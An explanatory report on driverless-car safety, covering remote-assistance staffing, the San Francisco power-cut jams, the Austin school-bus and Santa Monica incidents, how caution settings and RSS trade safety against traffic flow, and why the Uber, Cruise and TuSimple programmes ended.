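In 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 workers per car and that they stepped in every 2.5 to five miles, according to DSHR's Blog (2023). Cruise's response gave the most specific figures on remote assistance. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, said the cars received it 2 to 4 per cent of the time. According to Gizmodo, the company added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles and that the cars often started these sessions proactively.

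Cruise also said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. This fits Vogt's percentages, since 15 cars that each need help 2 per cent of the time would keep one assistant busy for 30 per cent of a shift, and 20 cars at 4 per cent would keep one busy for 80 per cent. The 1.5 workers per car must therefore include many people in other jobs.

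Waymo has disclosed how many remote assistants it has on duty, but not how often they help. At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of them work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo then told Senator Markey that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which would mean one agent for about every 43 vehicles. Waymo treats its actual ratio as confidential, and the fleet has grown by about half since then.

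Waymo's cars may still have needed more than half as much help as Cruise's. They drove about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles of driving per hour for each agent on duty. If an answer takes 30 seconds and agents are busy half the time, each agent could give 60 answers an hour, or one every 5.7 miles, which is close to Cruise's figure. The true rate could be much lower. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen materially, but it gives no numbers.

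All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Motional, another robotaxi developer, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. This suggests its cars have become better at getting round obstacles, but the percentages don't show the total number of interactions.

Markey's report also criticises Waymo for using overseas staff who don't need an American driving licence. The median delay in sending information is 250 milliseconds for Waymo's overseas centres and 150 for its American ones. The extra tenth of a second would matter if someone were steering a moving car, but it hardly matters when they are answering a question about a stationary one. A more reasonable concern is that overseas staff may lack local knowledge. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules and keeps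 its most complex emergency work, such as responding to collisions, in the United States.

### How a queue forms

Suppose 3,000 cars each need 30 seconds of help every 20 minutes. (These numbers are illustrative, not Waymo's.) Together they make 150 requests a minute, and each takes half a minute, so they keep 75 people busy on average. The operator would need somewhat more than 75 on duty because requests sometimes bunch up.

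If a citywide event made every car need help ten times as often, the operator would need 750 people. With only 75, it could still give just 150 answers a minute, so each car would get one every 20 minutes instead of every two. If the cars had to wait for their answers, each would drive for a minute and a half, then stand still for about 18 minutes before someone helped it. At any moment, about 2,700 of the 3,000 cars would be waiting.

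Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can add people, move requests to another centre or make fewer cars available. These measures should work if requests for help rise slowly, but in a sudden surge the cars are already on the road, and few companies could find hundreds of trained staff within minutes.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted this precaution during its early deployment and that it had worked in smaller power cuts.

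Traffic signals began to fail around noon. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the state's public utilities commission that its cars had no notable problems with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections until someone replied, adding to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and began parking the cars or calling them back to its depots.

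Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The SFCTA, the county transportation authority, described over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stops as cars. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, over four for every long stop. Most crossings therefore went well, but a minority of cars got stuck, and they were enough to block streets.

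*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. In seven of the incidents reported to the city, Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The backlog can't explain every case, because firefighters had to move a Waymo near the substation at around 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests.

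Emergency dispatchers also spent two hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold, making 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call lasted 53 minutes. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because cancelling new rides doesn't clear cars that are already stuck. The agency admits that its records are incomplete and that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. But the hotline had already failed in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

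A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking one another. A remote assistant who helps one car may achieve nothing if the car in front is waiting for a different assistant. Staff would need to see the whole jam and clear the cars in the right order.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there make fewer requests. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules requiring backup remote staff for such failures. Waymo's remedy is more practical for this kind of surge, since removing nine tenths of the requests is easier than finding ten times as many people. But it helps only when Waymo knows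 what is causing the requests. An earthquake could prompt different requests on every street and damage the phone network, so the case for requiring backup staff and rehearsed emergency plans is still strong.

### A wrong answer at a school bus

In Austin, the remote assistant had only a simple question to answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road.

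The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, a fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, followed by the car behind. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB described this sequence in a preliminary report and has not yet determined the probable cause.

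The mistake probably wasn't caused by a slow connection or by an agent lacking an American licence, two explanations Markey's office asked about. The agent was in Michigan, and the bus had been stopped long enough for four cars to pass it, so a fraction of a second's delay should have made no difference. The wording of the question may have contributed, because the agent had to give a single answer about both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. The agent may also have misread the image or expected a routine case. Waymo measures its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage haste, though the NTSB hasn't reported that it did here.

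The companies told Markey that their cars can reject unsafe advice, but that protection is weakest when a car needs a fact it can't establish itself. If a remote assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse, but if it can't tell whether a bus's signals are active, it has much less basis for rejecting the assistant's answer. A sensible rule would keep the car stopped unless two people independently agree that it may pass, since stopping for inactive signals only causes a short delay, while passing active ones could kill a child.

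### What remote staff cannot prevent

A human fallback works best for problems that the car detects and that arise one at a time, such as a fallen branch across a lane. If a car doesn't detect that it is in a closed freeway lane, it won't send a request for help, however many people are on duty.

Some failures also happen too fast for remote staff to prevent. According to the NTSB, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. A remote assistant helped only after the collision, by calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb. At 17 mph, a car travels about 38 metres in five seconds, so even a prompt remote response would come too late to avoid hitting a pedestrian a few metres ahead. Waymo leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car.

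Remote staff cannot fix other failures. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymos idling in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours. A remote assistant can suggest a path to a car that has stopped for guidance, but someone has to get through the same traffic to collect a car with a flat battery.

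## How cautious should a driverless car be?

A driverless car should be most cautious where someone could suddenly step in front of it, but it can't be that cautious on every street. A car that yields to everyone blocks traffic and may be hit from behind, while one that pushes forward breaks traffic rules and frightens pedestrians. Waymo made its cars more assertive in 2025 because passive cars were getting in the way. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica while driving well below the speed limit.

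### Why stopping can be dangerous

Driverless cars that stop in the wrong place can block a whole intersection. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) quoted a social-media post about six Cruise cars that stood at a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes, two of them on the wrong side of the road. During the city's power cut in December 2025, stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance and a fire crew.

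A sudden stop can also cause a crash. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), with a human driver 15 metres behind at the same speed. The car mistakes a plastic bag for an obstacle and brakes hard, at 8 m/s². If the human driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², they hit the stopped car at about 27 mph. If the driverless car had braked at 3 m/s², the human driver would have stopped about 11 metres behind it.

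Waymo's cars had 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than the human benchmark, so their caution hasn't made them worse than human drivers in this respect. But that is smaller than the 96 per cent reduction at intersections, and front-to-rear crashes make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17 per cent of those expected of human drivers. This doesn't prove that Waymo's cars brake too readily, because the figures don't show which car hit the other, and if a fleet avoids most other crashes, the kind it is least able to prevent will make up a larger share of those that remain.

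### Which settings make a car cautious?

Engineers can make a car more assertive without improving how well it sees or steers, for example by raising the penalty its planning software gives to delay. A typical planner scores each possible path, with penalties for risk, discomfort, rule-breaking and lost time, and picks the path with the lowest total. Suppose it gives 30 points to crossing the centre line and one point to each second of waiting (the numbers are invented). The car will wait behind a stopped delivery van if the software predicts that the van will leave within 30 seconds. If engineers raise the penalty for waiting to three points a second, the car will wait only if the software predicts that the van will leave within ten.

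Another setting is gap acceptance, the shortest gap in traffic that the car will turn or merge into. If oncoming cars arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per second, a car that needs a gap of *T* seconds will wait on average

(e^(λT) − 1)/λ − T

seconds. With one oncoming car every three seconds, a car that accepts a six-second gap waits about 13 seconds. It waits 32 seconds if it needs an eight-second gap, and 71 seconds if it needs ten. A modest increase in caution can therefore hold up everyone behind the car for much longer.

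The software also needs assumptions about what other people will do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, turned such assumptions into a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Under RSS, a car should never cause a crash and should allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS can't guarantee that the car will avoid every crash, because a car with traffic on all sides may have nowhere to go.

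### How one assumption changes the following distance

For following distance, RSS uses a worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes less hard. If both start at speed *v*, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

Here *ρ* is the rear car's response time, *a* is its acceleration during that time, *b* is its braking rate afterwards, and *B* is the front car's braking rate. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

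Suppose one car is following another, both at 15 m/s, and the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² for the half second it takes to respond. It covers 7.75 metres in that time and reaches 16 m/s. The car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 14.1 metres. If the follower then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 32 metres to stop, so the safe gap is 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 26 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 21.3 metres, and the safe gap falls to 15 metres.

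The table also shows how many cars one lane could carry per hour if each was five metres long and kept exactly this gap.

| Assumed braking | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Follower 6 m/s², car in front 8 m/s² | 15.0 m | 2,700 |
| Follower 4 m/s², car in front 8 m/s² | 25.7 m | 1,760 |
| Follower 4 m/s², car in front stops instantly | 39.8 m | 1,210 |

The shorter gap is safe only if the assumption is true. If the software assumes braking of 6 m/s² but worn tyres limit it to 4 m/s², the car could hit the one in front at about 21 mph in the worst case.

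Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following their rules (RSS) will never hit the one in front as long as their assumptions hold. They want regulators to help choose the values used in those assumptions, because stricter values cover more real situations but slow traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a study of the logic of RSS, treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

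RSS makes a similar compromise about people the car can't see. It lets a car assume that a child hidden behind a parked car won't jump into the road, since otherwise it would have to crawl along every street with parked cars. But the assumed limits on how fast a hidden person or vehicle might move can vary with location and road type, so an operator could make its cars more cautious outside a school without slowing them elsewhere.

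### Waymo makes its cars more assertive

By June 2025, people in San Francisco had noticed a change in how Waymo's cars drove. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), drawing on a San Francisco Chronicle report, described cars that began rolling forward when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. Many human drivers do this too, although it is technically against the rules.

Waymo confirmed that the change was deliberate. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". For example, they now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. Ludwick said that passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*), so the company also had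 a commercial reason for it.

One regular passenger told Bindley that she had stopped avoiding Waymos for trips downtown, where one had once left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. A pedestrian was displeased when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of them despite a sign forbidding it. They didn't issue a ticket because there was no driver to give it to, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025).

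These incidents don't show that the new settings made violations more common. Apart from the San Bruno stop, the evidence is mostly eyewitness accounts, and Ludwick wouldn't discuss specific cases. Waymo's cars also seem to have broken traffic laws before 2025. Thubron writes in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after reports of 17 crashes and five possible traffic violations. NHTSA then identified further incidents, including cars that drove in opposing lanes near oncoming traffic or entered construction zones. To measure the effect of the new settings, investigators would need violations per mile before and after the change.

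Waymo's injury-crash rate hasn't obviously risen since the change, but that rate doesn't measure how often the cars startle pedestrians without touching them. Features meant to keep traffic moving can also fail dangerously, as did the one that led to the school-bus recall.

Tesla lets private owners choose how assertively its supervised system drives. In late 2025, the profiles ranged from "Sloth" to "Mad Max" and differed in speed and in how readily the car changed lanes. Giving a robotaxi passenger the same choice would be harder to justify, since the passenger isn't responsible for the driving and pedestrians would bear much of the risk.

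### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica. It turned left and drove up 24th Street at 17 mph, past five cars queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car and hurried across the road through the gap in front of that car. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

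This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the car. Early reports described the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The queue strengthens the case for caution, because a driver who sees cars lined up outside a school at drop-off time should expect a child to get out of one.

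Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model of a human driver, a fully attentive person would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the impact energy. The difference is plausible because, if both brake at 7 m/s², the car only has to start braking about 0.3 seconds before the person does.

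But the comparison seems to assume that the person was also driving at 17 mph. If so, it shows the benefit of reacting faster once the child appeared, but not whether a careful driver would already have slowed down.

Waymo's own figures suggest that its car would have stopped just short of the child if it had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. Braking from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square of the speed by 253 (289 minus 36), while stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of only 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have been enough. The attentive human driver in Waymo's comparison would also have stopped in time from about 12 mph, assuming they took at least half a second to react and braked at 7 m/s². These are rough estimates from rounded speeds, and the NTSB hasn't published its own figure for the impact speed.

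People disagree about how a human would have driven in the Santa Monica crash. A writer on the car website The Autopian said a human would probably have hit the child too. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported criticism from labour leaders and calls to suspend Waymo's service.

There is also a dispute about whether the car had been speeding. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argued that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the car could also have left the slower zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph within seven metres by accelerating gently, at about 0.9 m/s². The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give the car's speed inside the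 15 mph zone.

NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", including whether it kept to speed limits near the school. It asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, choose a speed there and detect groups of children, but the public copy of the company's reply leaves out the answers. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion.

### Drive as people do, or obey the law to the letter?

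The arguments for making a driverless car drive as people do are that others can predict its movements and that traffic rules sometimes conflict. Ludwick gives the example of a car stuck behind a delivery truck. The car must not cross the double yellow line, but it must not obstruct traffic either. A human driver would normally go round the truck.

The case for obeying traffic law exactly is that the public can know the rules in advance and the police can check whether a car follows them. Programming more than 4,000 cars to roll through stop signs would be a company policy rather than one driver's decision. Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident, told Bindley that she rolls through stop signs when it's safe but doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.

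A car can reasonably break a rule when following it would break another rule or create a hazard, as long as breaking it endangers nobody. Passing the delivery truck when the opposite lane is clear meets that test. Rolling towards a pedestrian who is still on the crossing doesn't, because it saves only a second or two and no other rule requires it. Operators could publish the exceptions they allow so that regulators and the public can object to them.

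Neither approach would necessarily have prevented the Santa Monica collision. The car's speed of 17 mph was within the limit where it hit the child, and many human drivers would probably have gone at least as fast. A driverless fleet can adopt a stricter rule and slow to 12 mph past every queue outside a school at drop-off time. Slowing from 17 mph to 12 mph for 100 metres would add five to six seconds to a trip. The Waymo on 24th Street was carrying no passengers, so this would not have delayed anyone in the car.

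## Why did single crashes end the programmes of Uber, Cruise and TuSimple?

All three programmes lasted more than a year after their crashes. Uber sold its self-driving division 33 months after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. General Motors (GM) stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis 14 months after a Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. TuSimple, which developed self-driving trucks, began closing its American business 20 months after one of its trucks swerved into a concrete barrier. The crashes did serious damage, but each programme also had other problems by the time it ended.

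### Uber's test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car had been approaching at about 44 mph with one safety driver aboard. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian. The table uses data from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

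| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
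| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed the system to expect people to cross outside marked crossings, although its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing so.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back the brakes for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the safety driver took over, but it gave the driver no warning. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. By then it could not, so the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39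 mph. If the car had braked at the software's limit of 7 m/s² as soon as the emergency was detected, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to reach full force.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. These results may be too favourable, because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash, which suggests that it could have solved them beforehand.

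That left the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague at the edge of the lanes from 637 feet away, a distance that takes almost ten seconds to cover at 45 mph. The officer's task was easier than the safety driver's, because the officer knew where to look and was driving at only 5 mph. Even so, the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact.

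Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, partly to run more cars. Cameras recorded the safety drivers, but Uber seldom checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Those few checks still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber therefore knew that multiple drivers used their phones, yet it relied on a single person to make up for the delayed braking and the disabled Volvo system.

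The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the Uber crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona suspended the company's testing a week later. Uber gave investigators detailed data from the car, set up a safety department, put a second person back in each car and removed the braking delay. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Road tests resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

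Investors still thought the division was valuable. In April 2019, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank agreed to put $1 billion into it. Uber sold it to Aurora in December 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand for rides and Uber was trying to stem its losses, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The crash probably slowed the division and made it less attractive to keep, but Uber had fixed the technical causes of the crash two years before the sale.

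### Cruise's car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, at about 9:29 p.m., a woman walked into a crossing in central San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, then fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, where 2.9 seconds later a driverless Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph.

When Cruise released the findings of an outside investigation, it said that its car had "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian, which is firmer than what the investigation found. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that reconstructed the crash for Cruise, concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and thought that a human driver would probably have hit her. Its analysis is attached to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public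 Utilities Commission.

The car's next action was much harder to excuse. It was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision with a person, but pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. Just before the impact, the lidar units that tracked objects for the collision software could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath, at up to 7.7 mph.

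The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software didn't accept the spot as a stopping place. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't classify or track them. The car stopped only after its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Cruise's cars could drive up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over, so she might have been dragged further if the software hadn't registered a fault.

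Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Doing so made sense after a scrape with another vehicle, but not when the software couldn't tell whether someone was under the car. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and not driven on without checking.

### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed. But senior managers were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. They decided not to correct the company's public statement, and staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

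For officials, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, then answer questions. Its staff didn't plan to raise the dragging themselves, even though notes from a preparatory meeting called it the "biggest issue". The results varied by agency:

- NHTSA saw a video that kept freezing, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent the full video less than three hours later.
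- California's DMV said it saw a video that ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered playing the full version, and a search of the presenter's computer couldn't settle the matter. The DMV received its own copy ten days later.
- The Public Utilities Commission heard about the crash by phone, without the dragging. A Cruise employee said he had offered to show the video, which the commission's analyst denied. Cruise supplied it on 19 October.
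- San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the full video without interruption that afternoon. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes.

NHTSA requires operators to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report, filed on 3 October, and stated in its second, a week later, that there was nothing to update. A poor internet connection doesn't explain these omissions. A paralegal prepared both reports with little supervision. Cruise included the dragging only in its third report, on 3 November.

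By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless operations in California. It said in its order of 24 October that the cars might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian and that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover manoeuvre. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

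Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and found no proof that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. The best evidence for this finding is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video, which showed the dragging, within hours. The law firm instead blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. But Cruise and GM had commissioned the firm's report, and the lawyers didn't interview any regulators. They also heard that one employee had expressed relief that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. Fortune (2024) reported that they couldn't establish exactly what Cruise's remote staff had seen.

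In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which changed how its intent looked. A plan to answer officials' questions could also leave them uninformed, since officials who don't know that a car moved have no reason to ask about it.

The software engineer Dan Luu argues that the behaviour condemned in the report is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies. If he's right, replacing Cruise's managers wouldn't have solved the wider problem. A company used to releasing selected facts about a phone app needs different habits when a regulator has to decide whether its cars can stay on the road.

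The penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle a state case that could have led to a $1.5 million fine. Cruise paid $112,500 in that case, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 under its agreement with prosecutors, about $2.1 million in all. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. It invested another $850 million in June 2024, then announced on 10 December that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

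### TuSimple's outdated command

TuSimple's crash was the least harmful of the three. On 6 April 2022, one of its trucks, with people in the cab, suddenly turned left on Interstate 10 near Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was seriously hurt.

That August, The Wall Street Journal described an internal TuSimple report on the crash. According to the report, someone in the cab had not properly restarted the driving system before engaging it, and the system carried out a left-turn command that was about two and a half minutes old. At 65 mph, the truck would have travelled about 2.7 miles in that time. TuSimple publicly blamed human error and said it had added an automatic check to prevent a repeat.

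Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that this explanation was misleading, because the driving system had turned the wheel and common safeguards would have prevented the turn. They had a good case, since a computer can check a command's timestamp and reject the command if it is too old. One person's mistake during a restart should not have been enough to steer a truck into a barrier. TuSimple's remedy was an automatic check, which also suggests that the system had lacked a necessary safeguard.

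TuSimple then had problems largely unrelated to the crash. In October 2022, its board dismissed the chief executive during an investigation into the company's dealings with Hydron, a truck start-up with Chinese funding. He denied wrongdoing. The truck maker Navistar ended its partnership with TuSimple that December. A year later, TuSimple said it would wind down its American operations and concentrate on Asia. In 2024 it agreed to a $189 million settlement with shareholders, who had accused it of overstating the safety of its technology and concealing its ties to Hydron.

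| | Uber | Cruise | TuSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical cause | Software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and delayed braking | Software mistook a frontal collision for a side collision and pulled over | System carried out an old steering command |
| Organisational cause | No safety plan; one poorly supervised safety driver | Nobody in overall charge of the response | No safeguard against an incomplete restart |
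| Disclosure | Detailed data for investigators | No mention of the dragging in key meetings or the first two federal reports | Public explanation of human error; internal findings emerged through the press |
| Money | $1 billion from investors after the crash; $400 million from Uber to Aurora at the sale | About $2.1 million in penalties; over $10 billion spent by GM | $189 million shareholder settlement |
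| Outcome | Sale to Aurora, December 2020 | End of GM's robotaxi funding, December 2024 | US closure announced, December 2023 |

### Did one crash kill each programme?

The severity of the crashes doesn't explain the outcomes well. Uber's crash killed someone and TuSimple's caused no serious injuries, yet TuSimple closed its American business sooner after its crash than Uber sold its division. Waymo has kept growing, though its figures, which count crashes regardless of fault, include three with a serious injury or a death. Pony.ai lost its permit for driverless testing in California after one of its cars hit a road divider in October 2021. It instead expanded in China, where it now has one of the largest fleets.

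A programme can also end without such a crash. Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022 after its owners decided to spend their money elsewhere.

Candour matters more in the Cruise case, since the DMV cited the missing information as one reason for the suspension. But the DMV's other reason was that the cars might be unsafe after a collision, so it might have suspended them even if Cruise had disclosed everything on the first morning. Uber cooperated with investigators and still gave up its programme. Waymo published its account of the Santa Monica collision and kept its service running, but the child involved had only minor injuries, so the case doesn't show whether candour would have protected Waymo after a crash as bad as Cruise's.

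The explanation that the owners were no longer willing to fund the programmes fits all three cases, but partly because any loss-making programme ends when nobody will fund it. It is more useful to ask how much each crash affected the owners' decision.

The crash probably had a large effect on GM's decision to end Cruise's robotaxi programme. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by ending it, nearly 500 times what Cruise paid in penalties. The suspension was so expensive mainly because Cruise still had to pay its engineers while its cars earned nothing. In October 2024, six weeks before GM withdrew, Alphabet and other investors put $5.6 billion into Waymo, which already had a growing paid service. Cruise lost its permit because of the crash and its poor disclosure, and fell further behind Waymo during the lost year. GM might have withdrawn even without the crash, but it would then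 have been closing a working service.

These three cases are well known because the programmes ended, so they can't show how likely a serious crash is to end a programme. A fair estimate would need to include every serious crash, even those after which the operator carried on. It would also need to compare similar crashes that companies reported with different degrees of candour, but no other driverless company has had a crash much like Cruise's and reported it fully from the start.

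Candour benefits other road users whether or not it saves the company. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the fault. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify it, so the cars kept driving for another three weeks with software that could drag someone else. By 2 November, Cruise had developed an update that it said would have kept the car stationary after the collision. If Cruise had told the DMV about the dragging and parked its cars on the first day, it might have lost only about a month of service, though the DMV could have insisted on a longer stop.

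## Did competition and growth targets make driverless cars less safe?

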